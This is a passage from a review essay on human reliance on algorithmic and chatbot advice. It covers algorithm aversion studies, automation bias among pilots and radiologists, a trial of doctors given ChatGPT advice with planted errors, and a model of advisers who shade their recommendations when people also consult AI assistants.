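Other experiments show that feedback can also make people rely on an algorithm more. Irlenbusch describes forecasting tasks by Filiz and colleagues in which experience and feedback reduced aversion, as people learned how the algorithm's performance compared with their own. Chevrier and colleagues found that people decided whether to delegate mainly by expected payoff, rather than by how often or how badly the algorithm erred. In a hiring study by Dargnies and colleagues, managers overestimated their own ability to pick recruits, and delegated more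 once they saw their own errors. Dietvorst's participants did not rely on the algorithm more after seeing their own errors. Feedback seems to increase reliance when it makes the algorithm's advantage obvious, and to reduce it when people notice only that the algorithm makes mistakes. People may not learn in the same way from a chatbot's errors, since a chatbot answers many kinds of question and may be good at some and bad at others.

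A more direct test is to show people an algorithm's errors and then measure how much weight they give its advice, instead of whether they choose to use it. In two preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans in advance), participants saw that an algorithm was good but not perfect, and then received identical advice under different labels. The researchers expected to find algorithm aversion and didn't. Visible errors may therefore put people off mainly when they must accept or refuse the algorithm as a whole. The experiments on adjustment are consistent with this, since participants who decide how much weight to give advice always keep some control over the result. A person who consults a chatbot also keeps that control, so the weight experiments are a better guide to what happens after she asks, though the choice experiments may be more useful for predicting whether she goes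 back to it after a bad answer.

In three preregistered experiments by other researchers, 1,500 participants also relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than on advice from other people. In one experiment, they estimated how many people were in a picture. But such studies usually compare the algorithm with a stranger or a crowd of strangers. When Önkal and colleagues compared statistical methods with human experts in a 2009 study cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people gave the experts more weight. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is more likely to compare its advice with a doctor's than with that of strangers.

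### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many studies to estimate an average effect and to look for conditions that make it larger or smaller. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They tested many features of the participants and tasks, but only information that hinted at the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

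The gap between 32% and 48% is about as large as the effect of the algorithmic label in the photograph and song tasks. People may therefore treat the word "algorithm" as one more hint that the advice is good, at least for questions that involve numbers. If so, the label should no longer increase their reliance on the advice, and may even reduce it, wherever they expect a machine to do worse than a person.

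Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tested a version of this idea on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Every study compared preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable people would think AI was in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. Participants preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task needed no personal treatment, as in predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer humans if either condition fails.

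This may help explain why seeing the model at work put off so many more people in the admissions task than in the airline task. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, people who had done the admissions task rated themselves better than the model at treating each student individually. In the larger airline study, people thought the model was better at treating each state individually. People don't tend to worry that a state's circumstances are unique, as they might with a student's. The pension offer involves both sorts of question, so under this account the woman should readily accept a chatbot's calculation of what her pension is worth, but prefer a person's advice on whether someone with her health and family should give it up.

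Coders rather than participants gave the ratings, so the test depends on the coders correctly guessing what people think of AI. Those opinions may also have changed since the older studies. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the review covers robots as well as software, and attitudes as well as behaviour, so its overall pattern is only partly about how people use advice.

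*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments, reports a small average preference against AI of −0.21 standard deviations. It covers 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. If responses to humans and to AI both followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Logg and colleagues found effects about twice as large in favour of the algorithm in the photograph and attraction experiments.

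This average hides a lot of variation. According to the consumer meta-analysis, resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how the studies were done. How a study pays its participants, for example, can matter. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed.

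Another meta-analysis compares people who judge advice as bystanders with people who must decide whether to follow it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarizes the results: bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, but people who had to decide preferred to follow humans. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan from a human than from an AI, but rated the AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

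Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found a similar result for bystanders in a preregistered online experiment. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

If these results hold for chatbots, a survey that asks people to rate an AI's advice will overstate their willingness to follow it. Stated preferences can also understate that willingness. Himmelstein and Budescu found in 2023 that people who said they preferred human advice didn't necessarily use it more.

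The preference for following humans seems to conflict with the experiments by Logg and colleagues, whose participants had to act on the advice and gave the algorithm more weight. The American Marketing Association highlights that the preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. This may explain some of the conflict, since estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, as Logg's participants did, has little personal relevance. People may resist AI advice more when the decision matters a great deal to them, as with a pension or a course of treatment. But these studies compare AI with a human adviser, and many people who consult a chatbot don't have one available. They are choosing between the chatbot's judgement and their own, and when people faced that kind of choice, most accepted the algorithm until they learned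 that it made mistakes.

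## Automated aids in cockpits and clinics

Pilots and radiologists often get a machine's advice whether or not they ask for it. A cockpit warning system runs for the whole flight, and in some hospitals software analyses every scan before a doctor opens it. People therefore consult these aids every time, and only what they do with the advice can vary. Research on such aids began long before chatbots and provides much of the evidence on what happens when people follow a machine's wrong advice.

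In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse and disuse. Use means voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) attributes both failures partly to a mismatch between people's trust and what the machine can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrust it when their trust falls short. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

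Lee and See add that besides having the right overall level of trust, people should trust good systems more than mediocre ones, and should trust one system more for some functions than for others. Trust doesn't fully determine whether people rely on an aid. An operator may trust it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

### Errors of omission and commission

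In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design and results. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the plane passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students also had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

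An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. An error of commission occurs when someone follows the aid's wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In one experiment with students, the aid failed to flag six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

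| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events in the 1999 article, the students did better with the aid than without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about six on the 12 events where it failed. The abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of those 12 events. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on about one event in five.

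The students relied on the aid more than their opinions of it would suggest. On average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect.

Differences between students were more informative. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. These figures come from only 39 students, who answered the questions after flying, so their behaviour may have shaped their opinions.

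Skitka then tried to prevent the errors, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students in training that they must check every instruction. Students who learned specifically about the two kinds of error made fewer errors of commission, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many silent events as everyone else.

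### Alarms and silence

An alarm gives advice both when it sounds, which means people should act, and when it is silent, which implies they can safely attend to something else. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when it is silent "reliance", using the second word more narrowly than usual.

In principle, false alarms and misses should each weaken a different one of these two responses. Someone who has heard many false alarms has reason to doubt the next alarm, but no reason to doubt that silence means there is no problem. If an alarm often misses problems, its user should keep checking while it is silent but still act at once when it sounds.

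Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. The students tracked a moving target while using a hard-to-read gauge to work out whether a system had failed, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

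Students whose alarm missed failures responded as the theory predicts. They acted every time it sounded, and caught about 95% of the failures it missed by checking the gauge themselves. False alarms caused wider problems. Students in that group sensibly went along with only 35% of the false alarms, but they also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent. They were apparently still checking the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

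False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has an engine fault, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds on 5% of normal flights. In 100,000 flights, it will detect 99 faults and give 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. A pilot who hesitates when it sounds has good reason to doubt it, but may be slow to respond to a real fault.

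### Radiologists and the second reader

Medicine is a harder test than the flight simulator because a radiologist has no perfect gauge to check the software against. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast X-rays. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

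These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. An error rate of 30% right after a perfect start may also be unusual.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study of a real commercial tool, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error.

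The tool's false alarms did not do the same harm. When it wrongly marked healthy cases as suspicious, readers judged them healthy more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). The tool gave each suspicious area a score, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one healthy case with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two with the tool.

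Radiologists can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays. On average, AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and overlooking the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same ambiguous shadow, the AI's agreement is weak confirmation. Treating it as an independent opinion would make the radiologist too confident, even if she usually gives the AI too little weight.

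Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied an always-on software system in ordinary hospital work. In their records, 389 radiologists read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

That gap may reflect how often each kind of result is right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such models caught 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of patients without one. If one patient in ten had a clot, a model with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time when it found no clot, but only 41% of the time when it flagged one. A well-calibrated radiologist would therefore question its flags far more often than its negative results. The hospital's own software may have been more accurate than this, so the calculation explains the direction of the gap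 but not its size.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become too willing to defer. Agreement rates alone aren't enough to tell which, or to tell how many of the clots the radiologists would have found without the flags.

Radiologists could still choose to do something like consulting the software, by hovering over an alert, and some did so much more than others. Those who hovered over 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the software and the 45% group examined its findings closely, which would mean that opposite habits can produce the same agreement rate.

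### Doctors and chatbots with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

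Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

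The 14-point average probably understates the harm done by a wrong answer that a doctor read. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was 28 points. If the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. But half of the recommendations were wrong. If only one in ten had been wrong and doctors had behaved the same way, the average loss across all cases would have been just under three points. Doctors who rarely meet an error might check less carefully, though, which would make each error more harmful.

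The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors would have been better off without the flawed advice. An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), did have such a group. Its 50 doctors worked through similar written cases, and access to a language model made no significant difference. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access closed about an eighth of that gap. They may have fallen short partly because of how they phrased their questions and partly because they gave good answers too little weight.

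Evidence from real patients gives less cause for concern that doctors copy a chatbot's advice, but it is also less informative about how much weight they give it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups' notes, which showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors evidently didn't paste in the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But they may have ignored the chatbot, or it may have suggested what they would have done anyway.

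### Why doctors both over-rely and under-rely

The same attitude to AI can produce both sets of results. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot disagree on 100 cases, and the chatbot is right in 70 of them and the doctor in 30. If she adopts its answer half the time, regardless of which of them is right, she will reject 35 correct answers and adopt 15 wrong ones. Researchers who plant errors will see the wrong answers she adopts and conclude that she over-relies on AI, while those who test an accurate model will see the correct answers she rejects and conclude that she under-relies on it. Because she can't tell good advice from bad, changing her overall level of trust would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

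How hard advice is to check should therefore matter, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which automation bias grew as checking became more complex. But the bias can still occur when checking is easy, as it did among Skitka's students, who needed only to glance at a gauge.

Workload may explain why people don't check. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. But workload can't be the whole explanation. The planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had over 12 minutes per case, compared with the nine or so that doctors in the 2024 trial took.

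People can also look at something and still miss it. In the Nottingham study, when the tool had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on it slightly less often and for slightly less time (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). Such small changes seem unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in detection by themselves. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it encourages employers to respond with more training or new procedures, which don't address every cause of the errors.

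Accountability has mixed effects. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Irlenbusch lists ways accountability can go wrong, including defensive rejection of an AI and excessive conformity to it. A doctor may have reason to do either, depending on whether they expect blame for following the software or for overruling it.

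Confidence in their own judgement protects people from bad advice but can also keep them from using good advice. Experience usually brings confidence, and it partly protected Dratsch's radiologists from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often. But the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' forecasting experiments gave little weight to advice of any kind. In the hospital records, experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the software.

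Distrust of machines explains less about how people respond to advice than one might expect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was attributed to an AI.

### From a compulsory aid to an optional chatbot

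The planted-error trial shows that making advice optional doesn't prevent errors of commission. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and they had medical degrees and had learned about its weaknesses. The woman with the pension offer has less knowledge to help her spot a wrong answer, and that lack of knowledge may be why she asks. Studies of professionals therefore probably understate this risk for private users.

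Errors of omission carry over less directly to chatbots. A chatbot doesn't normally watch over her affairs, so she has no reason to take its silence between conversations as a sign that all is well. But within a conversation, what it leaves out can mislead her. If she pastes in the agreement and the chatbot lists three clauses that need attention, she may assume the others are safe, much as the mammogram readers seem to have assumed that unmarked areas were clear.

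A chatbot that recommends seeing a professional about every mild headache resembles an alarm that sounds on normal flights. A pilot can only respond less to the alarm, but a private user can stop asking the chatbot. False alarms would therefore probably lower the consultation rate as well, and this effect might never appear in a study of how much weight people give the advice. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), which deals with optional aids, adds that people may misuse or neglect an aid because they do not realise that they have both an automated and a manual option. This cause does not arise with compulsory aids. Someone may never think of asking a chatbot about a pension, or may ask one without considering a pensions adviser.

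Private users also get less practice. The hospital radiologists had many scans from which to learn when the software was right. The woman will probably accept or refuse a pension buyout only once, and may not learn for twenty years whether the chatbot's figure was fair. She has more time than a pilot, and her own money is at stake, which may make her check more carefully. But to check a pension valuation, she has to find another source and understand it. Even with the right answer on the screen, most of Skitka's students followed at least four of the six wrong instructions.

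## A model and an experiment that separate consultation from weight

People often ask a chatbot about something a professional has already advised them on. The professional may come to expect this and change the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri built their model to work out what a professional who expects this should do. In the model, how often people consult the assistant and how much weight they give its advice affect the professional differently.

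The adviser wants the person's decision to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or whatever suits the adviser's employer. The adviser can find out what the assistant will recommend by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether a particular person will consult it. So the adviser has to give the same recommendation to people who consult the assistant and people who don't.

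### How the person combines the figures

The person averages her own view with whatever advice she gets, and gives more weight to sources she considers more precise. Her own view counts as 1 and the adviser's figure counts as r_A, which is the variance of her own view divided by the variance she expects in the adviser's errors. If r_A is 1, she thinks the adviser's figure is exactly as reliable as hers, and if it is 2, twice as precise. The assistant's figure counts as r_P, defined in the same way. This gives two decision rules:

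without the assistant: decision = (own view + r_A × adviser's figure) / (1 + r_A)

with the assistant: decision = (own view + r_A × adviser's figure + r_P × assistant's figure) / (1 + r_A + r_P)

Relative trust, t, is r_P / (1 + r_A). In the second rule, the assistant's weight is r_P / (1 + r_A + r_P), and dividing the top and bottom by 1 + r_A gives t / (1 + t). This fraction is the assistant's weight of advice if the "first estimate" is the decision she would have made after hearing only the adviser. Relative trust is therefore a measure of reliance, despite its name.

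Suppose the woman with the pension offer thinks that 100 (in thousands) would be fair, and her former employer, acting as the adviser, also wants her to settle on 100. This time the chatbot would suggest 130. She considers all three figures equally reliable, so r_A and r_P are both 1, t is 0.5, and the chatbot's weight is one third. She consults it with probability p = 0.5. If the employer recommends 100, she settles on 100 without the chatbot and on 110 with it. She therefore misses the employer's target by 10 half the time, and the expected squared error is 0.5 × 10² = 50.

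### Why the adviser shades its recommendation

The employer can do better by recommending less than it wants her to accept. If it goes x below 100, her decision without the chatbot lands x/2 below the target, and her decision with the chatbot lands 10 − x/3 above it. The expected squared error becomes

0.5 × (x/2)² + 0.5 × (10 − x/3)²

which is lowest when x is about 9.2. The employer's best recommendation is therefore about 90.8. She then settles on 95.4 if she hasn't asked the chatbot and on 106.9 if she has, and the expected squared error falls from 50 to about 34.6.

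Liu and Sinchaisri call this counteraction. It makes the result worse in one case to make it better in the other. If 100 is the fair sum, a woman who never consults a chatbot gets worse advice because other people do.

The general solution has three parts:

best recommendation = target + (target − own view) / r_A + Δ × (target − assistant's figure)

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

The middle part corrects the person's own view and has nothing to do with the chatbot. Had the woman started at 80, the employer would have added 20 to its recommendation, and her decisions would have come out exactly as before. The last part is the shading, and Δ is its strength. Even with the best shading, an expected squared error remains:

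p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (target − assistant's figure)²

### Why occasional consultation causes the most trouble

With everything else in the example held fixed, the consultation rate changes the results as follows.

| Consultation rate, p | Best recommendation | Expected squared error without shading | Expected squared error with shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 98.6 | 10 | 9.5 |
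| 0.5 | 90.8 | 50 | 34.6 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 90 | 18 |
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 0 |

If nobody consults the chatbot, the employer has nothing to offset. If everybody does, the employer recommends 70 to offset the chatbot's 130. The average of 100, 70 and 130 is then 100, so the chatbot has no net influence. If only some people consult it, the employer needs different recommendations for those who do and those who don't, but can give only one.

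The remaining error peaks at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is 0.6 here. The peak is above one half because shading by one point moves the decision by half a point when she hasn't consulted the chatbot, but by only a third of a point when she has. The employer therefore shades cautiously until consultation is fairly common.

This is why consultation and weight have to be kept separate. Someone who consults the chatbot every time and gives its advice a weight of one sixth is, on average, influenced as much as someone who consults it half the time and gives it a weight of one third. But the employer can offset the chatbot's influence exactly for the first person, while the second leaves it with an error of 34.6.

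Relative trust has a simpler effect on the remaining error, which grows as t rises. Two people with the same t leave the employer with the same error, even if one of them trusts both advisers far more than the other does. But the amount of shading rises with t and then falls. With p at 0.5 and r_A at 1, the employer's best recommendation drops from 90.8 when t is 0.5 to 87.6 when t is about 1.4, then climbs back to 91.9 when t is 5. When t is 5, the chatbot has five sixths of the weight, and cancelling its advice completely would take a recommendation of −200, which would leave anyone who hadn't consulted it at −50. The employer does better to shade only a little and accept that the chatbot will sway the people who consult it.

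All this assumes the employer knows p. If it lowers its recommendation to 90.8 because it thinks half of its former staff ask a chatbot, but only one in ten does, its expected squared error is 24, compared with 10 if it had recommended 100. Misjudging p by this much is plausible, because surveys and usage records differ widely on how often people consult chatbots.

The employer also needs to predict the chatbot's answer, and chatbots don't always give the same one. In an extension of the model, the employer adjusts its advice to offset the answer it expects, but it can't offset the unpredictable variation around that answer. If the chatbot's figure varies around 130 with a standard deviation of 15, the expected error in the example rises by 12.5, to about 47. Even if everyone consults the chatbot, the error then no longer falls to zero.

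An adviser who can't or won't shade could try to become more credible. Suppose the employer keeps recommending 100 but persuades the woman, perhaps with an independent certificate, that its figure is three times as precise as hers. Its expected squared error falls from 50 to 18, which is lower than with shading. But credibility costs money, and the employer gains less from it as chatbot use spreads if the woman's own view is wrong and the chatbot happens to correct it.

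### When the assistant seems to know the user

A chatbot that has helped someone for months may seem to have information about her that an employer's software can't have. Liu and Sinchaisri model this by dividing the person's uncertainty into a general part and a personal part. She believes that the software's figure covers only the general part and that the chatbot's figure covers both.

In the pension example, suppose she thinks half of the uncertainty is personal (her health, her savings, how long her mother lived). The employer's r_A then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chatbot's r_P rises from 1 to 1.25. Relative trust rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the chatbot's weight from 33% to 45%. The employer now shades its advice all the way to 82.8 and still has an expected squared error of about 72, twice what it was.

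This result depends entirely on her belief. The chatbot's figure is still 130, and it may not have used her circumstances at all. The model only shows what would follow if people responded to personalised advice this way, and trials would be needed to find out whether they do.

### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri tested parts of the model in an online experiment, the City Manager Game, which 69 students played as a university course assignment. Over 32 scored rounds, they forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. As in other judge-advisor experiments, they made one forecast before the advice stage and another after it, and the final forecast counted for three quarters of the round's score. The advice was scripted but was labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert.

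When participants saw both AI recommendations, the weights that best fitted their final forecasts were 0.35 for their own first forecast, 0.37 for the enterprise AI and 0.28 for the personal AI. Relative trust, which is the personal AI's weight divided by the sum of the other two, was therefore 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.60. According to the model, an adviser facing these people would be worst off if they consulted the personal AI about 58% of the time.

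These weights also allow a check on the averaging rule. If the rule holds, the weight given to a sole adviser should be 0.44 for the personal AI and 0.52 for the enterprise AI. The measured weights were 0.55 and 0.65. Both predictions fall inside the 95% intervals, but those intervals are wide (0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI), so this is a weak test of the rule.

The weights don't describe individuals well either. When Liu and Sinchaisri used them to predict participants' forecasts in later rounds, the predictions were off by 30 units on average, more than the 25 units by which the participants' forecasts missed the true outcome.

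The game produced no evidence that people favoured one kind of adviser. In rounds with a single adviser, the fitted weight was 0.55 for both the human expert and the personal AI, and 0.65 for the enterprise AI. Averaging each person's weight of advice reverses the order, giving 0.44 for the expert, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the enterprise AI. None of these differences could be distinguished from chance.

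### Effort as a barrier to consultation

In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They could also skip it.

| Code length | Time limit | Tried to get the advice | Got the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 characters | 10 seconds | 49.3% | 43.5% |
| 8 characters | 10 seconds | 45.7% | 39.9% |
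| 10 characters | 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 characters | 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% |

Across both time limits, consultation fell from 50.7% with the shortest code to 24.6% with the longest. More than half of that fall came from people who tried to consult but failed. If attempts had succeeded as often as they did with the four-character code, consultation would have been about 40% with the longest. Slow typing rarely stops people from getting a chatbot's advice, so the attempt rate, which fell by only 11 points, is a better guide to chatbot use.

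Even that smaller fall may not be due to effort. Everyone got the codes in the same order, from short to long, so participants may have tried less often because they were bored or had decided that the advice wasn't worth having.

People also differed far more in how often they consulted than a single consultation rate suggests. If everyone had the same chance of consulting in each of the two rounds with four-character codes, about 17 people would have got the advice in neither round, 34 in one and 18 in both. The actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29. Some of the 20 people who got no advice in any of the ten rounds may have tried to get it.

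If half of a crowd always consult and half never do, an adviser who can't tell the two groups apart faces the same problem as if everyone tossed a coin to decide whether to consult. But an adviser can learn who has which habit. An employer that knew which of its former staff always asked a chatbot could recommend 70 to them and 100 to the rest, and hit its target every time.

Making an adviser harder to consult can also change what people think of it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a language model's answer. People in one group had to click a second button if the question was on a topic where they had beaten the model in a warm-up quiz. With this button, they saw a reminder of both scores and a question asking whether they really wanted to see the model's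 answer.

That group looked at the model's answers less often on every topic, including biology, where nobody had to click twice. They also thought the model was less accurate. The reminder may have had more effect than the second click. It probably reduced both how often they looked at the model's answers and how much weight they gave them, but it had little effect on their scores.

The effort of explaining a problem is a milder barrier to consulting ordinary chatbots. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One rejected any prompt shorter than 20 words, which is still much less than someone has to type to get useful advice on a pension. Another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased the workload.

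### Whether shading improved the forecasts

In the last part of the game, the enterprise AI sometimes gave shaded advice, which offset the personal AI's error. For example, if the personal AI's figure was 40 too high, the enterprise AI's was 40 too low, so that averaging the two would give the exact answer. The comparison uses three rounds per person in which the personal AI's advice was also on screen. The enterprise AI's advice was shaded in two of these rounds and ordinary in one.

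Final forecasts missed by an average of 24.9 with shaded advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The within-person difference averaged −5.5 (95% interval −15.4 to 4.5), so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Of the 69 participants, 37 did better with shaded advice.

Shading had much less effect than it could have because participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecasts, which were often wrong. Averaging the two recommendations would have left no error. The adviser in the model would have corrected for the weight people kept on their own forecasts, but the one in the game gave everyone the same shaded figure regardless of their first forecast.

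The game also made the adviser's task easier than it would be in real life. It based the shaded figures on the true outcome, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. People saw shaded advice only alongside the personal AI's recommendation. The model's most distinctive prediction, that an adviser does worst when people consult the assistant some of the time, comes entirely from the harm that shading does to people who haven't consulted the assistant, which the game didn't test.

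### Whether consultation and weight are independent

In the model, p can rise while t stays the same. Among real people, whatever changes one may well change the other.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 US adults planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could request a plan written by ChatGPT. Participants requested it for 81% of events, and 16 people never did. For each event, they first rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Those with more confidence in the AI, or less in themselves, were more likely to request its plan. Among those who requested it, the same two ratings predicted how closely their own plan resembled the AI's.

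But the ratings predicted whether people asked for advice much better than how closely they followed it. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, but raised the similarity between the person's plan and the AI's by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason may be that over half the plans were already more than 80% similar to the AI's, which left little room for confidence to make a difference.

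Participants' broader opinions followed the same pattern. Those who said at the end that the AI had helped them plan had asked for its advice more often, but none of the attitudes Colombatto and colleagues measured clearly predicted how much of the advice people used. In this experiment, stated trust was a fair guide to who would consult the AI but not to how far they would follow it.

Money may also affect both how often people seek advice and how much weight they give it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were more likely to override AI advice when correct answers earned money. Contestants on the Norwegian game show, whose advisers were human, asked for advice more often as the stakes rose.

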